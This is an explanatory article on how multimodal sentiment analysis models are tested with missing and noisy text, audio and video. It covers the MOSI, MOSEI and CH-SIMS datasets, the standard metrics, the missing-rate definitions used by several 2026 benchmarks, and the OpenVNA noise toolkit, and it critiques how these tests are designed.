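# Testing multimodal sentiment models with noisy and missing text, audio or video, and what clean test scores leave out

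## The task, the datasets and what a test score measures

Multimodal sentiment analysis is the task of predicting how positive or negative a speaker is from their words, the sound of their voice and video of their face and body. Researchers call these channels modalities and usually shorten them to text, audio and video. *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) names digital marketing and distance education among the task's uses. The models are neural networks that learn from clips people have rated, and developers judge them by how closely their output matches human ratings on clips held back for testing. Those test clips have an audible voice, a visible face and a correct transcript. In everyday use, a camera may fail or speech recognition software may get a word wrong. Tests with noisy and missing inputs measure how much such faults affect the models' predictions.

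In one clip from CMU-MOSI, the oldest of the three standard datasets, a speaker on YouTube smiles and nods while saying "And quite honestly I wish I've seen this over the summer." The words alone could express regret or mild praise. Five people who watched the clip rated it +1.6 on average, on a scale from -3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive). The task is for a model to output a number close to that average.

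Software first turns each modality into a sequence of numbers, called features. *CH-SIMS* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical set-up. BERT, a language model from Google, turns each token of the transcript into a list of 768 numbers. Librosa, an audio library, produces 33 numbers for each short slice of sound, covering pitch and the make-up of the sound across frequencies. OpenFace tracks the face 30 times a second and records the position of 68 facial landmarks, the movement of particular muscles, the angle of the head and the direction of gaze, which comes to 709 numbers per frame. *Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Modalities via Semantic-aware Completeness based Reconstruction* (Choi, Joe and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same three tools. The average MOSI clip lasts 4.2 seconds and contains 12 words, so it becomes about a dozen text vectors and 126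 video frames.

A fusion model then combines the three sequences. The simplest kind condenses each sequence into one summary vector, joins the three vectors end to end and passes them through a few more layers. The Tensor Fusion Network, from 2017, multiplies every element of each summary by every element of the other two, which lets it represent combinations such as a neutral sentence with a smile. Newer models use attention, which lets one modality reweight another moment by moment. In each design, the last layer outputs a single sentiment score, and training reduces the difference between that score and the human rating.

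The first experiment on MOSI used much cruder features, namely counts of words and word pairs, plus four gestures marked by hand. For the clip above, Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues (2016), in *MOSI*, got a neutral score of 0.14 from the words alone and 1.97 from the smile and nod alone. A model that paired each word with each gesture gave 1.4, close to the human score of 1.6. The researchers picked that clip to illustrate the benefit of combining modalities. Over the whole dataset the benefit was modest, with the average error falling from 1.18 points with words alone to 1.10 with words and gestures paired.

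### The three datasets

Amir Zadeh of Carnegie Mellon University (the CMU in the names) led the work on the first two datasets, and Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University built the third.

| Dataset | Clips and source | Label scale | Training / validation / test clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | 2,199 from 93 YouTube videos, in English | -3 to +3 | 1,284 / 229 / 686 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 23,453 from 3,228 YouTube videos, in English | -3 to +3 | 16,326 / 1,871 / 4,659 |
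| CH-SIMS | 2,281 from 60 films, TV series and variety shows, in Mandarin | -1 to +1 | 1,368 / 456 / 457 |

The 2016 MOSI paper has no fixed test set because its experiments used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The split in the table comes from *MIAR* (2026), a recent model paper. Its MOSEI split has 22,856 clips, about 600 fewer than the dataset's creators counted.

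Each MOSI label is the average of five crowd workers' ratings. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. MOSEI used three crowd workers per sentence and covers 1,000 speakers and 250 topics, while MOSI has 89 speakers.

CH-SIMS differs in having four labels per clip, so researchers can measure how often the modalities disagree. Five students rated the transcript alone, then the audio, then the silent video, and finally the full clip, choosing negative, neutral or positive each time. Each label is the average of their choices. Text and video ratings were furthest apart, while the audio rating was closest to the rating of the full clip, probably because a listener also hears the words.

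The datasets also differ in how they separate training from testing. For MOSI, Zadeh and his co-authors kept each speaker's clips in a single split, because a model tested on familiar speakers may fail on new ones. For CH-SIMS, Yu and colleagues shuffled all the clips before splitting them. The dataset has 2,281 clips from 474 speakers, so many people almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets. Its scores are therefore weaker evidence of how a model handles new speakers.

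### What makes a test set clean

A clean test set is one in which every modality is present and nobody has added corruption. The clips in these datasets were also selected for quality, especially in MOSEI. Zadeh, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild*, used face detection to find YouTube videos with one person in the frame. They rejected videos with moving cameras, such as selfies recorded while walking, and accepted only those whose uploader had supplied a manual, properly punctuated transcript. Fourteen judges then spent three months checking the picture, sound and transcript of each of the remaining 5,000 videos and rejected about a third, leaving 3,228. Further automatic checks used the software's confidence scores for tracking the face and matching the transcript to the sound.

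MOSI's creators selected videos less strictly. They chose video blogs in which one person mostly looks at the camera, but accepted cheap microphones, uneven lighting and varying backgrounds. They took more care with the text. An expert transcribed every video, a second person corrected the transcript, software matched each word to its moment in the audio, and someone checked the timings by hand. For CH-SIMS, Yu and colleagues required the speaker's face and voice to appear together, allowed no other face in the shot and were wary of strong accents. The clips still include awkward head poses and partly hidden faces. Most are performances by actors, who Yu and colleagues think show negative feelings more expressively than positive ones.

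MOSI was also filtered by what the speakers said. Two annotators marked the segments that expressed an opinion, and only those 2,199 segments received sentiment ratings. The other 1,503, about 40% of the total, were statements of fact and were left out. A system running on a whole video would have to handle those too, and find the boundaries between opinions itself.

*M-SENA* (Mao, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) notes that most earlier models start from a ready-made package of MOSI and MOSEI features, distributed by Carnegie Mellon, instead of the videos themselves. It adds that the description of how those features were extracted is too vague for anyone to reproduce them exactly. A test on that package begins after feature extraction, so the score measures the fusion model but not the face tracking and transcription that a working product would need.

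### The measures

Five invented clips are enough to show how the standard measures work. The ratings are on the MOSI scale.

| Clip | Human rating | Model output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.4 | +1.6 | 0.8 |
| B | +1.0 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.0 | -0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | -0.6 | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| E | -1.8 | -1.4 | 0.4 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the last column, here 0.56, and lower is better. Correlation measures whether outputs rise and fall with the ratings, and here it is 0.94 out of a possible 1. It does not depend on the scale of the outputs, so if the model halved them all, the correlation would stay at 0.94 while the MAE rose to 0.86.

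Seven-class accuracy (Acc-7) rounds ratings and outputs to the nearest whole number and counts exact matches. Clips A and C match, so the score is 40%. Clip A counts as correct despite an error of 0.8, because its rating and output both round to 2, but clip E counts as wrong with an error of only 0.4. Choi and colleagues therefore argue that MAE and correlation measure precision better. CH-SIMS has a narrower scale, so papers report three-class and five-class accuracy on it instead.

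Two-class accuracy (Acc-2), the figure that papers quote most, measures only how often the model gets the sign right. Many papers leave out neutral clips, such as C, because they have no sign. The model is then right on A, B and E and wrong on D, so it scores 75%. Other papers, such as *Multilogue-Net* (2020), count neutral clips as positive. Clip C then becomes a second mistake, and the same model scores 60%.

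The effect on real data is smaller but still big enough to change how models rank. Choi and colleagues report Acc-2 with and without neutral clips for each model, averaged over ten levels of missing input. On MOSEI, TF-Mamba scores 76.1% without neutral clips and 72.5% with them, while MISA scores 72.2% without them and 74.2% with them. Anyone comparing Acc-2 across papers has to check which rule each one used, and some papers do not state it.

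F1 combines precision, the share of clips the model put in a class that belong there, and recall, the share of clips belonging to that class that the model found. With neutral clips left out, the example model puts A, B and D in the positive class. Two of those three are correct, and it found both clips that are actually positive, so its F1 for that class is 0.80. It correctly labels one of the two negative clips and misses the other, so its F1 for the negative class is 0.67. Weighted F1 averages the two scores in proportion to the number of clips that belong to each class, which gives 0.73 here.

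Researchers report F1 beside accuracy because an imbalanced test set can inflate accuracy. In CH-SIMS, 317 of the 457 test clips (69.37%) have a rating of zero or below. An early-fusion network trained by Yu and colleagues scored exactly 69.37% on Acc-2 in all five training runs, with a correlation close to zero. Those figures fit a model that gives the same answer for every clip. Such a model would have a weighted F1 of 56.82% on this test set, which is the number Mao and colleagues later published for the same network. The original paper reports 81.91%, which is the F1 of the larger class alone. Class imbalance can also inflate Acc-7 on MOSEI, where 41.8% of clips are neutral according to *MIAR*, so a model that always outputs zero would score around 40%.

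All of these measures assume a scale from negative to positive. Emotion recognition, a related task, sorts clips into categories such as anger, sadness and joy, of which anger and sadness would both count as negative in sentiment analysis. MOSEI supports both tasks because its crowd workers also scored each sentence for six emotions. Some robustness tests also cover both. Lin and colleagues use MOSI and MOSEI for sentiment and two dialogue datasets for emotion: IEMOCAP, with ten actors and six emotions, and MELD, with scenes from the TV series *Friends* and seven emotions. Emotion recognition is scored by accuracy and weighted F1 over six or seven classes, so 60% on MELD may be a better result than 75% on a two-way choice between positive and negative.

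### Clean scores

In 2022, Mao and colleagues trained eleven models on both English datasets using the same procedure and averaged five runs of each. With all three modalities supplied, Acc-2 ranged from 77.0% to 84.3% on MOSI and from 81.2% to 84.9% on MOSEI. They do not say whether Acc-2 included neutral clips. MAE on MOSI ranged from 0.720 to 0.995.

Scores have risen since then, largely because language models have improved and nearly all of these systems get most of their score from the words. In the 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues, the best models that received only the transcript reached an F1 of 86.0% on MOSI and 85.5% on MOSEI with BERT, and 89.6% and 87.4% with DeBERTaV3-large, a bigger language model. All four figures exclude neutral clips. Audio and video were missing in these tests, and Lin and colleagues treat performance on complete input as the ceiling for such tests,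 so the best clean results in 2026 should be at least in the high eighties on both datasets.

Small accuracy gaps between models mean little on MOSI. One percentage point is about seven of its 686 test clips, or fewer if neutral clips are excluded. If every clip were an independent draw, an accuracy of 85% would have a margin of error of nearly three points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because clips from the same speaker are not independent.

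In 2016, Zadeh and his co-authors asked people to rate MOSI clips. The raters had an MAE of 0.61, compared with 1.39 for always predicting the average rating. One of the transcript-only models in the 2026 comparison has an MAE of 0.572. The two human and model figures come from different sets of clips, and a single rater's score will always differ somewhat from the average of five people's scores, so they do not prove that the model understands speakers better than people do. They do suggest that clean MOSI clips leave little room for the best models to improve.

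## Missing modalities: kinds of absence and how tests simulate them

A missing modality is one that is wholly or partly absent when the model makes its prediction. To simulate this, researchers usually take clean benchmark clips, remove all or part of a modality from each one and compare the model's output with the original human rating. The raters saw and heard the full clip. Someone who watched a silent version without captions might have rated it differently, so part of the error may come from the label and not from the model. CH-SIMS has separate ratings for each modality, which could help here, but *MissBench* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for incomplete inputs, uses only the CH-SIMS ratings of the full clips.

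### Kinds of absence

A whole modality disappears when a user switches off the camera, a microphone fails, or the feature-extraction software has no usable input. According to *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (2024), a survey, early researchers in audio-visual emotion recognition found that face detectors sometimes missed a partly covered face and that some recordings were too noisy to use, which left them with clips containing only sound or only pictures. *Detecting expressions with multimodal transformers* (2020) describes cases where a person moves out of the camera's view or the device cannot pick up their voice. Pham and colleagues also list privacy rules and limits on transcription as causes.

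Parts of a modality can go missing too. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes both partial and whole-modality absence with masks, lists of ones and zeros that mark what the model receives. A mask for partial absence has one entry for every step in a modality's sequence (a word, a slice of sound, a video frame), while a mask for whole-modality absence needs only three entries per clip, one for each modality. The paper follows earlier work by Yuan and colleagues in dividing partial absence into scattered gaps and one continuous gap. Scattered gaps resemble what happens when a speech recogniser skips occasional words or a face tracker loses the face for single frames. A continuous gap resembles what happens when a video call freezes or a speaker turns away for half a sentence.

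Chi, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Modality meets Meta Sampling (M3S)*, give a formula for the continuous kind. For a sequence of T steps and a missing rate r, the number of steps to delete is

k = T × r, rounded down.

For a sequence of T steps, the computer picks a random starting point between 0 and T − k and replaces the next k steps with zeros. Each modality has its own missing rate and starting point, so the gaps in the audio and video can fall at different times.

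The average MOSI clip has 126 video frames, and a deletion rate of 0.5 removes 63 of them, either scattered at random or in one continuous stretch. With scattered deletions, the longest gap is typically about six frames, or a fifth of a second, and a face changes little in that time. A continuous gap lasts 2.1 seconds and may hide an entire smile.

Words are less redundant than video frames. Choi and colleagues give the example of a sentence that has lost only the word "love", so its missing rate is low but most of its sentiment is gone. Other sentences can lose many words and keep their meaning. If a clip's sentiment depends on a single word, scattered deletion at a rate of 0.1 has a one in ten chance of removing it. A test score at that rate therefore averages a few clips that have lost nearly everything useful in the text with many that have lost almost nothing.

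Losing all of a modality can affect a model very differently from losing most of it. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) deletes one continuous span, increasing its length from 0% to 100% of the sequence in steps of 10%, for each of the seven combinations of damaged modalities. It repeats each test with five training runs and five span positions. The model's mean absolute error was about 0.648 with 80% of the text deleted and 0.801 with all of it deleted. Deleting the whole video gave an error of only 0.604, so the error on complete input was probably close to 0.60. If so, deleting the remaining 20% of the text raised the error about three times as much as deleting the first 80%.

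Tests also differ in whether every clip loses the same modalities. Under a fixed protocol, the tester removes the same modality or pair from all the test clips. This imitates a product that always lacks one or more modalities, such as a telephone helpline, which never has video. Three modalities give seven possible inputs: each one alone, each pair, and all three. *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026) scores all seven, using the complete set to check that training for robustness has not lowered performance on clean clips.

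Under a random protocol, what is missing varies from clip to clip, as it would with an unreliable connection or a speaker who moves in and out of view. Because clips lose their text at random, one model could get an easier test than another. The same paper therefore generates one set of masks per random seed and applies it to every model.

Some recent tests combine or subdivide these kinds of absence. *Senti-iFusion* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) deletes whole modalities from some clips and also erases between 0% and 100% of the steps in each modality, because both faults can occur together. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) removes parts of the picture. Its emotion-recognition benchmark, MIME, has seven versions of its clips: complete, without facial detail, without facial structure, without any picture, without sound, without sound or facial detail, and without sound or facial structure.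 Testers can therefore separate the loss of the face from the loss of everything else the camera records, such as posture and surroundings.

### Erasing part of every modality

The most widely copied procedure for simulating partial absence comes from *Towards Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Data* (Zhang, Wang and Yu, 2024), which introduced the model LNLN and adapted the procedure from earlier work by Yuan and colleagues. The tester chooses a missing rate r and applies it separately to each modality of each clip. This means replacing a random share r of the words in the transcript with BERT's token for unknown words, and setting a random share r of the time steps in the audio and in the video to zero. The tester scores the model on the whole test set at r = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, then averages the ten scores. Zhang and colleagues ran everything with three random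 seeds.

In their notation, all three modalities lose information after feature extraction. But the placeholder for a deleted word is an input to BERT, so words have to be deleted before extraction, and Choi and colleagues describe it in that order. BERT computes each word's features from the whole sentence, so deleting a word also changes the features of its neighbours. Deleting video frames or slices of audio doesn't change the features around them, because those have already been computed when the zeros are inserted.

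The average MOSI clip has 12 words, so a rate of 0.5 leaves six words and six placeholders, and a rate of 0.9 leaves about one word. The placeholders still show the model how long the sentence was and where the gaps are. A real speech recogniser that skips a word leaves no placeholder, and one that mishears a word usually puts a wrong word in its place, which is noise rather than absence. Zeros in the audio are also artificial, because a working microphone in a quiet room picks up some background hum, which Librosa turns into features that are not all zero.

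All three modalities have the same rate, so r = 1.0 would leave the model with no input, and Zhang and colleagues stop at 0.9. They treat the loss of a whole modality as a special case, with r = 1.0 for only one or two modalities, and test it separately. The average over the ten rates includes the clean test at r = 0, and the mean rate is 0.45.

This recipe is still in use, including by Choi and colleagues and in *Hierarchical Semantic Learning for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Missing Modalities* (2026), which erases random information within each modality of the same three datasets. The 2026 paper reports a correlation of 0.563 with human ratings on MOSI, compared with about 0.80 for the best BERT-based models that Lin and colleagues tested on complete MOSI clips. It also compares its results with a corrected LNLN result on CH-SIMS, so the CH-SIMS figures in the original LNLN paper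 should be used with caution.

### Removing whole modalities: MissMAC-Bench

Lin and colleagues built MissMAC-Bench around the loss of whole modalities, which they expect to be harder because the model has to compensate using the remaining ones. The benchmark has one fixed protocol and two random ones, which define the missing rate differently.

The dataset-level missing rate, MR, is the share of all modalities in the test set that are absent. If clip i lacks kᵢ of its three modalities and there are N clips,

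MR = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / (3 × N).

Every clip must keep at least one modality, so kᵢ is at most 2 and MR is at most two thirds. Lin and colleagues test rates from 0.1 to 0.7, using 0.7 to label that maximum, which requires every clip to lose exactly two modalities. At lower rates the losses can be uneven. For example, an MR of 0.5 could mean that half the clips lose two modalities and the other half lose one.

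The instance-level missing probability, MP, is the chance that each modality is absent from a given clip. The probability that a clip loses exactly k modalities is

p(k) = C(3, k) × MPᵏ × (1 − MP)³⁻ᵏ,

where C(3, k) is the number of ways to choose k modalities out of three. Since no clip may lose all three, Lin and colleagues rescale the probabilities for k = 0, 1 and 2 so that they add up to 1. With MP = 0.5, the unscaled values are 1/8, 3/8 and 3/8. After rescaling, one clip in seven stays complete, three in seven lose one modality and three in seven lose two.

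Lin and colleagues use MP values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and then 1.0 as the most severe case. The formula is undefined at 1.0 because all three permitted outcomes have a probability of zero, so rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero. As MP approaches 1, the rescaled chance of losing two modalities approaches 100%, so the natural extension of the formula is a test in which every clip keeps one modality, exactly as at MR = 0.7. Lin and colleagues describe MP = 1.0 more loosely, as the case in which each clip lacks at least one modality, which would allow many clips to keep two.

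Their results fit the wording rather than the formula. Nearly all the models do better at MP = 1.0 than at MR = 0.7, although the two tests would be the same if the formula held. With BERT, LNLN's seven-class accuracy on MOSI is 43.9% when it has only text and 15.6% when it has only audio and video. If it does about as well on any clip with or without text, it would score 25.0% when one clip in three keeps its text, as expected when each clip keeps one modality at random, and 29.8% when half the clips do. It scored 26.1% at MR = 0.7 and 29.8% at MP = 1.0. The same calculation for ALMT and EUAR comes within one percentage point in each case.

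If the benchmark chose evenly among the six ways to lose one or two modalities, it would remove 50% of modalities on average, and half the clips would keep their text because three of the six ways leave it in place. By the formula, MP = 0.7 removes 54% and MP = 0.9 removes 63%, so the "most severe" setting appears to be milder than both of these lower settings.

### Shared and imbalanced rates: MissBench

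Pham and colleagues also delete whole modalities, but they let the rate differ between modalities. Under a shared missing rate r, each modality has the same chance r of disappearing from a clip, independently of the other two. The probability of any particular pattern, in which d modalities are gone and 3 − d remain, is

P = rᵈ × (1 − r)³⁻ᵈ / (1 − r³).

The denominator excludes the case in which all modalities are missing. MissMAC-Bench's instance-level test uses the same calculation, though the rate has a different name in each benchmark.

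Under an imbalanced rate, audio, video and text each have their own chance of disappearing. The probability that a clip keeps its audio and video but loses its text, for example, is

P = (1 − r_audio) × (1 − r_video) × r_text / (1 − r_audio × r_video × r_text).

When a test drops each modality independently and excludes samples that lose all three, missing rates of 0.1 for audio, 0.2 for video and 0.6 for text leave 44% of the remaining samples without text but with both audio and video. With a shared rate of 0.3, the figure is 15%.

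MissBench fills each gap with zeros and also gives the model a mask that marks the absent modalities. This is realistic when the user has turned off the camera, but less so when a face tracker has locked onto a poster behind the speaker, because the system may not detect the error.

### What a rate of 0.5 or 0.7 removes

Excluding the clips that lose everything has a side effect on the rate. The excluded draws are the ones with the most missing data, so the clips that remain have lost less than the nominal rate suggests. When three modalities disappear independently, the share that is actually missing is

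(r − r³) / (1 − r³).

This is 0.375 / 0.875, or 43%, for r = 0.5 and 0.357 / 0.657, or 54%, for r = 0.7. Pham and colleagues write that the observed share approaches the nominal rate as the dataset grows, but by their own formula it approaches these lower figures.

| Test | What the rate counts | Missing at 0.5 | Missing at 0.7 | Clips with any text at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, partial erasure | Share of each sequence erased | 50% | 70% | Nearly all, with about 30% of their words |
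| Lin and colleagues, MR | Share of modalities absent from the test set | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Lin and colleagues, MP | Chance of losing each modality, before exclusion | 43% | 54% | 46% |
| Pham and colleagues, shared rate | Chance of losing each modality, before exclusion | 43% | 54% | 46% |

The last column assumes that each modality is equally likely to be missing. This assumption matters because models depend mostly on the words. At a nominal rate of 0.7, about 4% of the clips in a MissBench test are still complete and another 29% have lost only one modality. At MissMAC-Bench's MR of 0.7, every clip has lost two. If one model scores 60% on MissBench at "0.7" and another scores 57% on MissMAC-Bench at "0.7", the gap does not show which is more robust, because the two tests remove different numbers of modalities.

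How a test treats clips that lose every modality also matters. Drawing a new pattern for them gives the 54% in the table, while restoring one modality at random would give 59%. The direction of the scale can vary too. *Detecting expressions with multimodal transformers* uses 0 for a modality that is completely missing and 100 for one that is completely present.

### Equal averages, unequal modalities

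Pham and colleagues tested whether imbalance is harmful in itself by comparing a shared missing rate of 0.3 with imbalanced rates of 0.1 for audio, 0.2 for video and 0.6 for text, which also average 0.3. They trained six models under each condition and tested them on MOSI, averaging five runs. All six did worse under the imbalanced rates. The two-class accuracy of RedCore, a model designed for unequal rates, fell from 68.75% to 62.87%. Ada2I, which tries to balance how quickly a model learns from each modality, fell from 70.40% to 57.47%, and its correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.494 to 0.234. Since the average rate was the same, Pham and colleagues attribute the differences to the imbalance.

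The comparison has a confound, because 60% of clips lost their text under the imbalanced rates, compared with 28% under the shared rate. Any model that relies mainly on words would do worse with so many transcripts missing, whether or not the other two rates were equal. Pham and colleagues say they gave text the highest missing rate because it has a dominant role in many models, and they call the choice illustrative. In their own example of real imbalance, though, audio fails more often than transcripts do.

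Their appendix has the results needed to separate the two explanations. It assigns the same three missing rates in a different order, so that either video or audio is usually missing and text is missing at a rate of only 0.2. The table shows two-class accuracy on MOSI, in per cent.

| Model | All at 0.3 | Text at 0.6 | Video at 0.6 | Audio at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMIN | 67.20 | 61.80 | 74.13 | 73.73 |
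| GCNet | 67.59 | 64.33 | 70.78 | 70.73 |
| RedCore | 68.75 | 62.87 | 74.03 | 74.84 |
| MCE | 69.97 | 63.35 | 74.54 | 73.93 |
| Ada2I | 70.40 | 57.47 | 71.29 | 73.47 |
| OGM-GE | 68.24 | 59.76 | 71.85 | 71.74 |

When the imbalance leaves the text mostly available, every model scores higher than it did under equal missing rates. Ada2I's gain of 0.9 points with video mostly missing is well within the variation between its runs, but several other gains are between five and seven points. Imbalance can therefore help or hurt these models, depending on which modality it removes.

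A cleaner test holds the text rate constant. At an average of 0.5, the appendix includes settings that keep text at 0.5, as in the shared condition, but set audio and video to 0.2 and 0.8 or the reverse. In twelve comparisons with the shared rate across the six models, accuracy was higher under imbalance in ten and lower in two, by 0.2 and 1.6 points. On MOSI, then, a large imbalance between audio and video did little or no harm, and the losses in the headline comparison are almost certainly due to the missing text. Other data may behave differently. The models in *Detecting expressions with multimodal transformers* receive no text, and removing the video brought their agreement with human ratings close to zero, while removing the audio reduced it by about 2%.

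### Whether real absence is random

All three recipes decide by chance what to remove, regardless of who is speaking, where, or what they feel. *ICYM2I* (2025) applies Donald Rubin's classification of missing data, which is standard in statistics, to multimodal data. A modality is missing completely at random if its absence is independent of everything else, as when a cable breaks. It is missing at random, a confusing name, if its absence depends only on what the system has observed, as when a video service drops the picture whenever its log shows a slow connection. It is missing not at random if its absence depends on something unobserved, which could be what the model is trying to predict.

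The last possibility is serious for sentiment models because people who are upset may cover their face, turn away from the camera or stop talking. Suppose the face is hidden in 40 of 100 negative clips and 10 of 100 positive ones, so that video is missing from 25% of all clips. A random test at the same rate would hide the face in about 25 clips of each kind, and a hidden face would give no clue to the sentiment. In the original clips, a model that answered "negative" whenever the face was hidden would be right in 40 cases out of 50, so the random test could underestimate its accuracy. The test could overestimate the accuracy of a model that detects anger mainly from the face, because that model would lose its evidence on the clips where it most needs it.

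Faults can also depend on each other. A live system usually gets its transcript from speech recognition, so losing the audio also means losing the text. The random recipes drop the two independently. At a shared rate of 0.5, all seven permitted patterns in MissBench are equally likely, and two of them have text without audio. About 29% of the test clips would therefore be in a condition that such a system would rarely meet, unless it kept transcripts and discarded recordings for privacy. Independent draws also remove text and audio together less often than a live system would lose both. Lin and colleagues list correlated absence among the things their benchmark does not yet cover.

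None of the three benchmarks bases its missing rates on measurements of a working product, so we can't say which rate or pattern is typical. Random deletion also creates gaps in well-lit, clearly spoken clips, where they would seldom have occurred. *ICYM2I* notes that multimodal research has concentrated on examples with every modality present, and MOSEI's creators also screened out poor recordings, where a modality would be most likely to fail.

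## Noise: kinds of corruption and how tests inject it

In one MOSI clip the speaker says "And I was really upset about it," but SpeechBrain, an open-source automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, transcribed this as "And I was really set about it." Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Sentiment Word Aware Multimodal Refinement for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with ASR Errors*. This is modality noise, because the text is present and looks valid but is wrong.

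A missing modality reaches the model as zeros, a placeholder or a mask, which the model can learn to recognize in training. Noisy input has the same format as clean input. If "upset" is corrupted to "set", BERT still produces a vector for "set", and nothing in the input marks the word as an error.

Papers do not always distinguish noise from missing data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Noise-Resistant Multimodal Transformer for Emotion Recognition*, give background sounds as an example of noise, but in training their "noise" consists of erased stretches of features, which the previous section called a continuous gap. A result "under noise" may therefore come from a test with missing data, so the reader has to check how the researchers produced the noise.

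### Corrupting the features or the recording

In feature-level corruption, the tester leaves the clip alone and alters the numbers that the software extracted from it. The usual choice is Gaussian noise, which means adding a random amount to each number. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-aware Cross-sample Enhancement for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, scale it to the clip. A feature x becomes

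x + (s / 10) × σ × z,

where σ is the standard deviation of the features in that clip, z is a random draw from a normal distribution and s is the intensity, from 0 to 10. At s = 10 the noise varies as much as the features themselves. They also use salt-and-pepper noise, named after the white and black specks in a bad photograph, which replaces some features with the highest or lowest value in the clip.

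This method takes little work, gives exact control over severity, and works on datasets that researchers have only as features. Wu and colleagues left MOSEI out of their speech-recognition study because it did not come with the original clips for its features and labels, so they had no audio to transcribe.

Random noise lacks the structure of real faults. If the errors in the 126 video frames of an average MOSI clip are independent, a model that averages over the frames shrinks them by a factor of √126, or about 11. A smear on the lens that shifts every frame in the same direction does not average out. Adding Gaussian noise to a word's 768-number vector gives a vector that belongs to no word, whereas a speech recogniser's mistake gives the vector of a real but wrong word. Noise added separately to each modality also misses faults that spread from one to another.

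In raw-level corruption, the tester alters the picture, the sound or the transcript and then runs the feature extraction again, so the test also covers the extraction software. A face tracker given a blurred face may still find the landmarks, put them in the wrong place or lose the face altogether. Mao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Robust-MSA*, a demonstration tool from 2023, that a hidden face or a bad camera angle can make face detection fail, which fills the video features with zeros. Noise in the recording can therefore reach the fusion model as missing data.

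Tests that corrupt the raw data need the original recordings, and the tester must extract the features again for each new severity. The scores also depend on which face tracker and speech recogniser the tester picked. The noise is still artificial, because the tester adds it to a calm recording. People in a loud street raise their voices, which changes the pitch and loudness that the model measures, and adding traffic noise afterwards does not reproduce that change.

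### OpenVNA's catalogue

*OpenVNA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an open-source toolkit built mainly at Tsinghua University, has the widest collection of corruptions of raw input for testing these models.

| Modality | Corruption | How the toolkit produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Word erasure | Deletes words from the transcript |
| Text | Word replacement | Swaps words for other words |
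| Text | Speech-recognition errors | Uses the output of wav2vec2-large, a speech recogniser |
| Audio | Muffling and muting | Filters out high frequencies or lowers the volume |
| Audio | Reverberation | Applies filters that imitate a room or a hall |
| Audio | Coloured noise | Mixes in one of six kinds of synthetic noise |
| Audio | Background sound | Mixes in recordings of places such as parks and restaurants, or sudden noises |
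| Video | Occlusion | Draws a black box over part of the picture, or blacks out the screen |
| Video | Blur | Imitates frosted glass or an out-of-focus lens |
| Video | Pixel noise | Adds random amounts to pixel values |
| Video | Colour shifts | Changes brightness, contrast or saturation, inverts colours or swaps colour channels |

The "colour" of a noise describes how its energy is spread over frequencies. White noise has equal energy at all frequencies and sounds like a steady hiss, while brown noise is a low rumble. For each corruption, the tester sets a start, an end and an intensity. The paper's worked example blurs or blanks the picture for 80% of a clip at an intensity of 0.5 and adds reverberation at 0.3 to the whole soundtrack.

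Some of the listed corruptions, such as a deleted word, a muted microphone or a black screen, are really missing data created in the raw input. Of the others, poor light and restaurant noise are common in real use, while inverted colours would usually mean a software bug. Colour shifts may also have little effect on these models, because a dim picture changes the video features only if it confuses the face tracker.

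Random word replacement poorly simulates speech recognition errors, because recognisers tend to confuse words that sound alike. Replacing "upset" with "set" leaves a sentence that reads normally, whereas a randomly chosen word usually would not.

The toolkit's interactive part grew out of Robust-MSA, which places noise on individual words. The user uploads a video and corrects the automatic transcript, and the software matches each word to its moment in the recording. The user then drags one of six tools onto a word: blank screen, blur, mute, background noise, replace or remove. The software corrupts the matching modality for as long as the word lasts, and shows the features and the prediction before and after. A researcher can therefore compare a cough over "love" with the same cough over "the", whereas a test that corrupts random moments can only average the two effects.

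Mao and colleagues present the tool as a way to see how a tiny fault, such as a face hidden for a few frames, can flip a prediction. Their printed example is much cruder. They blank the whole video of one clip, and the output changes from "Positive" to "Neutral"; the features show that the model no longer detects a wink. The output is an average over several models, divided into three classes, so a small shift near a boundary could produce the same change of label. One chosen clip also can't show how often this happens.

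### Blur, background sound and the transcript

Yuan and colleagues tested eight models under two feature-level and four raw-level corruptions. They used MOSI and CH-SIMS v2, a 2022 successor to CH-SIMS with about twice as many clips. Each score is two-class accuracy averaged over a range of severities; a later section explains the formula. The table gives the mean score, in per cent, of the five models that they also trained without added noise.

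| Corruption | Applied to | CH-SIMS v2 | MOSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Video | 76.9 | 79.3 |
| Impulse noise (specks) | Video | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| White noise | Audio | 61.4 | 64.1 |
| Park sound | Audio | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| Scattered erasure | Features | 63.7 | 64.6 |
| Continuous erasure | Features | 65.1 | 65.6 |

Individual models score close to these means. On CH-SIMS v2, accuracy ranges from 76.1% to 77.6% under blur and from 59.1% to 63.8% under white noise or park sound, including the versions trained on noise. Background sound therefore lowers accuracy about as much as erasing the features at rates up to 100%.

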